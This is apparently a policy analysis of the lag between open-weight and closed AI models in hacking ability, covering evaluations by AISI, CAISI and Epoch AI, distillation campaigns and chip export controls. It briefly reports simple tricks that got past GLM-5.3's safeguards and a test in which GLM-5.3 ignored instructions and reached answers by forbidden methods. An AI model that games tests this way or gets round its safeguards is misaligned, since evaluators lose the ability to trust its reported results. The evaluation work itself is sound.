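Once a user installs a fix, that flaw is gone, whatever models attackers get later. How much safer this makes the user depends on how many similar flaws remain. Mozilla said in the spring that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. The unpublished flaw in Epoch AI's experiment shows that at least one bug useful to attackers remained in October, after months of scanning. Either Mozilla's searches had missed it or newer code had introduced it.

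Stronger models may find flaws that Mythos Preview overlooked, so a program that defenders have thoroughly checked with one generation of models may not be safe from attackers using the next. Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaws beyond human understanding, and expects defenders to get ahead eventually. Its evidence comes from a single program with an experienced security team, so the prospects for less well-maintained software are harder to judge.

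Changes to a program's design can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Mozilla had changed Firefox to block a method that researchers had used several times to escape its sandbox. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches, they saw the model try this method repeatedly and fail. Xiao and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Such work can take far longer than a patch, so a head start of four or five months may only be enough to begin it.

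Defenders can also use a restricted model to check new code before they release it. Many of Glasswing's partners already do this, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as its programmers make it. If vetted defenders kept getting better models some months before attackers did, they could check each new version of their software with a stronger model than attackers had when that version came out. Defenders would then benefit even if they couldn't fix the whole backlog of old flaws within one head start. People running old versions would still have to update to benefit.

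## How far open-weight models are behind

An attacker who cannot steal or borrow a vetted account usually has to wait for an open-weight model as good as the one defenders use. Several organisations have estimated this delay, and most of their estimates for hacking ability fall between four and seven months.

### Turning scores into months

To calculate a capability lag, testers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and subtract one release date from the other:

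lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with the same score or better.

In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on one kind of test but only Claude Opus 4.5 on another. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the first result implies a lag of 131 days, or a little over four months. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so the second implies a lag of 204 days, or nearly seven months. A slightly lower score can therefore add 73 days to the lag, because it moves the comparison back by a whole model.

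### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, reverse-engineering a program, attacking a website or breaking encryption. Of the 70 tasks, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

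At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI has 96 such tasks but used 70 so it could include results from earlier years. The matches were the same when it ran all 96 with 20 times as many tokens.

The long test, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and starts just after an intruder has got into the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared how far the models got on average.

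On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking even when it was new.

AISI gives the long tests less weight because it has few of them. They were also easier than a real attack in some ways, with no security staff responding and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a real break-in involves many steps, so the seven-month figure should be more relevant for an attacker who wants a model to work unsupervised, while the four-month figure may be more relevant for one who can take over when the model gets stuck.

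AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The fall to between four and seven months is probably real, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

### The American test of the same model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, used different tests and also concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the four-month estimate more credible.

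One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running arbitrary code. The score is the percentage of all available achievements the model earns. Another test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

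| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive, hardest set (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

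GLM-5.2 came out only ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it scored well under half as much on ExploitBench. A four-month lag is consistent with a gap this large because closed models improved so much between February and April. The models were much closer on the two school and science tests, but every model scored above 90 per cent on those, so they can no longer separate the best models from the merely good ones.

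CAISI combined its results with a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 per cent chance at a task would have a 91 per cent chance if its rating were 400 points higher.

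The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it reduces a model's hacking ability to a single number, which works poorly for a model that is excellent at one part of hacking and mediocre at another.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so GLM-5.2 was further behind in general than in hacking. Others rated it more highly. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, and Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Unpublished tests are a fairer check because developers can tune a model to do well on published ones.

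### Averages across many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many published tests into a general index of ability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by three months on average since the start of 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. So the general lag grew slightly over roughly the period in which AISI found that the lag in hacking ability shrank.

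For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older model if it beats that model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

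This rule favors open-weight models. If Epoch AI had used a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was still more than six months behind at the end of May, but its score was uncertain enough that it might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

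Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the lag for two further reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, as GLM-5.2 did on PortBench. Also, a closed model that its developer withholds may never be run on enough public tests to get a score.

Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. It draws on about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

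Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as equal to the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which in October meant March or April. This looks worse for open-weight models than AISI's result, but part of the difference may come from when the lag was measured. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and measured at that date, the lag would be only four to five months.

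An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. If a model is four months behind when it is released and its replacement comes three months later, the lag reaches seven months just before the replacement and averages five and a half. The lag on release day is the one to use for estimating when attackers will get a given capability, while the average is better for estimating how far behind they are on a random day.

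A fourth group, Lyptus Research, measured the length of hacking tasks that models can handle. It gave models 291 tasks, used ten professionals to estimate how long each would take a person, and found the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best closed models in early 2026, that was about three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also 5.7 months behind. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* identifies the open model as GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February. Since the lag equals one doubling time, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

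### GLM-5.3, level on one test and behind on another

All of these results except the October one came before GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced less than two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying it built the new model by training the same base model further.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of real software flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) compares this with 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to a few partners in June. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's result but slightly below the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for the older Mythos Preview. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was also weaker than Western ones on other security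 and coding tests.

By these scores, GLM-5.3 was about two months behind on CyberGym, if its near tie with Mythos 5, released on 9 June, counts as a match. On ExploitBench it was more than four months behind, because it had not quite caught up with a model released on 7 April. The ExploitBench comparison is rough, because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different parts of an attack. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger a known flaw, typically by making the program crash. ExploitBench also scores the steps after the crash, up to full control. Suppose two models each crash 84 programs out of 100, but one takes control of 60 and the other of 20. They would tie on a test that stopped at the crash, although the first would give an attacker control of three times as many programs.

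High scores also leave less room for models to differ. Once several models can trigger more than four-fifths of the flaws, the rest may be unusually hard, or parts of the test may be faulty. A one-point lead at that level is weak evidence that a model is better at hacking.

Developers have an obvious reason to lead with their best scores, so tests by outsiders matter more. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI, published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Z.ai's claim about the size of the jump.

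In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues went further and judged GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. If both models made the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12 and 14 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

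Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells safeguards as part of its product, so it gains if governments and customers see models without safeguards as dangerous. But it gains less from the finding that a free model nearly equals one it had charged for and kept from the public. Twelve days earlier, CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note.

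The security laboratory Irregular reported more modest results in October. GLM-5.3 completed three of the laboratory's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 seems to have been closer to the frontier on single exploits than on long attacks.

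Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. The title of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes one result. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden method scores higher than its hacking skill warrants. This could inflate any model's results, so testers have to read the logs as well as count the successes.

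### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI's models show how quickly such measurements go out of date. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot had published its weights, and on 23 July they released a preliminary assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which opens with a chart of ExploitBench results. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top US models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent. If these are ExploitBench scores, GLM-5.3 was about halfway between K3 and the top US models, with the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported three weeks later.

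Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 had come out four and a half months before Moonshot's announcement and about five months before the weights were published. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

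The new networks have better defences than the ones AISI used in the summer. One of them, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes up-to-date antivirus software on every machine and a ban on weaker login methods. Kimi and Mythos 5 used the same harness and hacking tools, but AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and tested Kimi as Moonshot supplied it.

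Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Similar results on all three networks strengthen the case that the models are comparable.

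Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI points out that Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June but not in December. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, seven weeks before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. The model AISI tested may therefore have been weaker than what Moonshot could have produced.

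### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates. For CAISI and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is the time between the releases of the models that the testers found comparable.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 (The Decoder) | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
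| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, mostly exploits | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on defended networks | 4.5–5 |

Some of the variation reflects real differences between skills. Open-weight models have been closer on short hacking tasks than on long attacks, and they can be further behind on skills unrelated to security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

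The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but a comparable model, Fable 5, reached the public only on 9 June. GLM-5.3 came 129 days after the announcement and 66 days after the public release. The announcement is the right starting point for judging a head start, because vetted defenders began using the capability then. A developer's own staff have a model even earlier, but that helps other defenders only if the company uses it to fix their software.

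Developers sometimes announce an open-weight model before its weights can be downloaded. Anyone could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from 24 October, but Moonshot could have monitored or blocked those users. Attackers couldn't run the model unsupervised until the weights were available.

Testers' results also depend on the harness and the effort they spend. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics tests and found GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. On a common programming test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because their instructions, tools and token limits differ. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

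More computing can make a larger difference than a better prompt. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks it could handle grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the same gain with a fixed budget would take ten months of progress.

An attacker might therefore make up for a weaker model by running it for longer, if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3-Codex did. Defenders can run their models for longer too, so this does not remove their lead. But a model's score under a low token limit is a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do with it. AISI's matches did not change when it raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, which suggests that closed and open-weight models gained similar amounts on short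 tasks.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. If all developers improve twice as fast, open-weight models can stay four months behind while the difference in ability doubles. Closed models did improve faster in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, above the trend of earlier reasoning models, and that in late October Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, close to the frontier. Defenders with access to the newest closed models may therefore have had a larger advantage in November than in the spring, even if the lag was the same.

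### Forecasts and what happened

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview in six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. By Anthropic's measurements, Z.ai had such a model, GLM-5.3, after about ten weeks, less than half the six-month minimum.

The forecast was about many companies, though, so one company getting there early does not refute it. Whether GLM-5.3 counts as "like" Mythos Preview depends on the test. It does on Anthropic's exploits and probably on Epoch AI's index, but Irregular found it still behind the leaders at long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case because it matched Mythos 5, a later model, on long attacks before the forecast period began.

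Axios reported that the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that models would dramatically increase cyber threats within months. They were right about the capability, but "months" is too vague to judge their timing.

In July, AISI deliberately avoided predicting whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. But adding AISI's figure of four to seven months to the date Mythos Preview was announced would have given a better forecast than Anthropic's. The expected date for an open-weight equal would then have been between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 arrived a week into that period, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived near its end.

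By the same calculation, open-weight models would catch up with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, between early January and early April 2027. This assumes that the lag stays where it was in 2026, with open-weight developers still able to catch up as fast as they did with Mythos Preview.

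## How open-weight developers catch up, and whether restriction slows them

The lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how open-weight developers catch up, although the forecast for GPT-6 Astra treats it as a fixed delay. Some catch-up methods need access to closed models. Keeping a model from the public might slow developers who need its answers to train on, but it would not slow those who could reach the same abilities alone.

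### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard costs less every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts images into categories with 93 per cent accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

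More efficient training has two effects, a distinction adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect lets a developer with a small budget reach a level that previously required a large one. The performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, get more from the same budget. Smaller developers therefore reach the leaders' earlier level while the leaders improve further. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most and spread from there. The leaders' advantage shrinks if further improvement stops being useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits.

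Neither effect depends on who may use the leaders' models. But cheaper training alone looks too slow to explain a lag of four to seven months. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these halve the cost of a given result about every 6.5 months. If a leader spends g times as much as a follower, the follower can afford to match the leader's present model after

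6.5 × log₂(g) months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. At the rate image programs became cheaper to train, a tenfold gap implies a lag of 22 months. This estimate is rough, because training costs may have fallen faster for language models and because companies also use computing to serve customers. Even so, open-weight developers probably have other ways to cut computing costs.

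### Copying methods

One way open-weight developers catch up is by using methods that other developers have already tested. Leading companies publish fewer of these methods than they once did. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas still spread when employees change jobs or when outsiders work out what a competitor did.

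Knowing that something is possible also helps developers catch up. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors released similar models within months, some trained with several times less computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead, then others identify the key advance and close the gap.

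Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. The leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight developers, and a follower who knows the method still needs perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Restricting access to a model does little to stop this kind of copying. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published the model's test results, so competitors who could not use the model still knew what to aim for.

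### GLM-5.3's two months of further training

Training a base model on text uses most of the computing power in a traditional training run. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, a stage called post-training. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and "every gain comes from post-training". The table gives some of Z.ai's own results.

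| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within two hours) | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The largest gains were in building exploits. noze concludes that developers can still get much better results on such tasks without changing a model's architecture.

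DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai trained the model on tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, and rewarded it when it succeeded. Z.ai's staff could not build enough workspaces, so AI agents built some of them. A separate agent checked that the tasks were solvable and scored the attempts. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can often check whether an exploit worked.

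Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the company is only partly right to call the model's hacking ability "emergent." Z.ai also says the ability developed faster than expected. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai intended the model to get better at finding flaws, but not to get so much better at exploiting them.

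A developer can evidently improve a model's hacking ability a lot in two months without training a new base model. It's less clear whether Z.ai did this without help from closed models. Post-training can include training on another model's answers, and Z.ai had not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3.

### What is known about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They object when competitors distil those models, but *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

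In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In April, the White House warned in a memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese organisations.

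The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven developers based in China. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Anthropic also attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot.

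The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. In the formula above, a fivefold saving would reduce a tenfold gap to a twofold one, and the catch-up time from 22 months to 6.5. The shorter time is close to the measured lag, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

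Blocking most of the distillation traffic might not help much. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, while researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total more than a trillion tokens, and blocking 90% of them would still have let through over 100 billion. Developers may do better by making their models' answers less useful for training, which Anthropic said in February it was working on.

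Sokhansanj, a legal researcher, doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. He points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the others but still made some of China's most powerful models. In Z.ai's table of CyberGym results, DeepSeek's August model scores 83.3 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scores 78.5, although Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign that Anthropic measured. The comparison is weak because DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges includes only those Anthropic had detected by February, and the September report describes additional use of Claude by DeepSeek. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities before the government adds new restrictions.

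The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can check claims of distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build the model (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). AI researchers replied that he had given no evidence, and they pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

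The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Because of the June shutdown, the public had had access to Fable for about three weeks at most when Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. That may be enough time to collect useful training data, but not to build a large model around it. If Moonshot did distil Fable, K3 acquired little of its skill at exploits. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5, Fable's less restricted counterpart.

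### Does a safeguarded public version give the lead away?

A developer can't easily distil a model that only a short list of organisations may use. Epoch AI listed this as a limit on distillation on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September report supports the point. Every distillation campaign Anthropic found targeted models open to the public, and it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

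The protection weakens once a public version appears. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos, so a distiller can collect that model's answers on everything Fable's safeguards allow, including most programming and reasoning. The safeguards hold back answers about hacking, but Anthropic's own experiments suggest that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous hacking or biology abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic benefits if people see distillation as dangerous, but the finding is also awkward for a company that sells Fable to the public.

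This and GLM-5.3's training suggest that an open-weight developer could plausibly get around the safeguards by improving its model's general reasoning with outputs from a public model, then teaching it hacking through practice. Nobody has shown publicly that Z.ai did this.

The dates also put a rough limit on how much time withholding Mythos Preview could have gained. The public got Fable, a model of the same class, 63 days after the announcement. If Z.ai depended on Fable's outputs, an earlier public release might have brought GLM-5.3 forward by up to 63 days. If it relied on its own practice tasks, or on outputs from older Claude models that were public throughout, the restriction gained no time by keeping outputs from Z.ai. The June shutdown could have added up to 19 days of delay, because it also cut off Fable's outputs.

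Restricting one developer's model also does little to slow distillers if they can use another's. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Distillers therefore depend more on the best public model from any developer than on access to one particular model.

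Vetting who gets the less restricted version of the strongest general models probably does little to slow distillation as long as the public gets a safeguarded version. Measures that target distillation seem to work better. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its planned November release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of such measures (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

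### Chips rented abroad

Open-weight developers also need chips, however much they copy. US export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could still rent computing power in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had used restricted chips in Thailand, probably for training.

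A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced US chips to a data centre abroad if the centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. A developer could still do useful post-training below the limit, but would struggle to train a new frontier model.

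Anonymous sources familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that, in the worst case, the company would lose all its overseas computing and expects the time between major releases would then grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, though one source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

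If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each of its major models were five months behind the frontier at release, doubling the interval between them from six months to 12 would raise the average lag from eight months to 11. The lag just before each new release would rise from 11 months to 17. The real increase would probably be smaller, because developers keep improving their models between major releases. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November while GLM-5.5 was late. However, a chip shortage could also leave each new model further behind at release.

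Chip controls could therefore lengthen the head start without stopping defenders in allied countries from using a model. Anthropic argues that the controls also limit distillation, because a developer needs advanced chips to use the outputs it collects at scale.

### Customers who go elsewhere

Restriction could also speed up open-weight developers by sending them customers. When American models refused to analyse a break-in at Hugging Face, the company turned to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released within days of the order that shut down Fable 5. Axios reported in June that China's open models could attract companies worldwide that wanted alternatives to expensive American ones. More customers would give open-weight developers more money for training and a stronger reason to keep publishing weights.

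Some of this demand would exist anyway because of price. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 costs as little as a quarter as much as comparable closed models, which is reason enough for many businesses to switch. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers switched because of refusals or restricted access rather than price.

Popularity also doesn't automatically bring in money. Z.ai's model card shows 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, but people who run the model on their own machines don't have to pay the company. Z.ai earns money from those who subscribe or pay for its hosted service, and serving them takes chips that it could otherwise use for training. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that demand for Kimi K3 was so strong in July that Moonshot ran short of computing power and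 stopped accepting new subscribers.

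## The argument that restriction is pointless

By the end of June 2026, some critics had concluded that restricting models was misdirected because it does little to slow open-weight developers, who catch up within months anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), a Lawfare commentary by Tom Uren, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wanted governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security.

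At about the same time, Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that public debate had fixed on the wrong model. Mythos ran on servers where its developer could watch for misuse, while anyone could run GLM-5.2 unobserved. Together, the two critics' argument has three premises:

1. Open-weight models soon match the models that developers restrict.
2. Attackers can run open-weight models privately, without safeguards.
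3. Most attacks don't need the best model.

If all three are true, restriction changes little, and the effort should go into defence.

The first premise was only partly true when they wrote. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that it matched Mythos at this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which it matched leading American models. But in CAISI's tests, it was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

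Kimi K3 did not close that gap in July. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, British and American testers found that K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in August, so the critics were about two months early, which barely weakens their argument about what will happen soon.

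### Running a model in private

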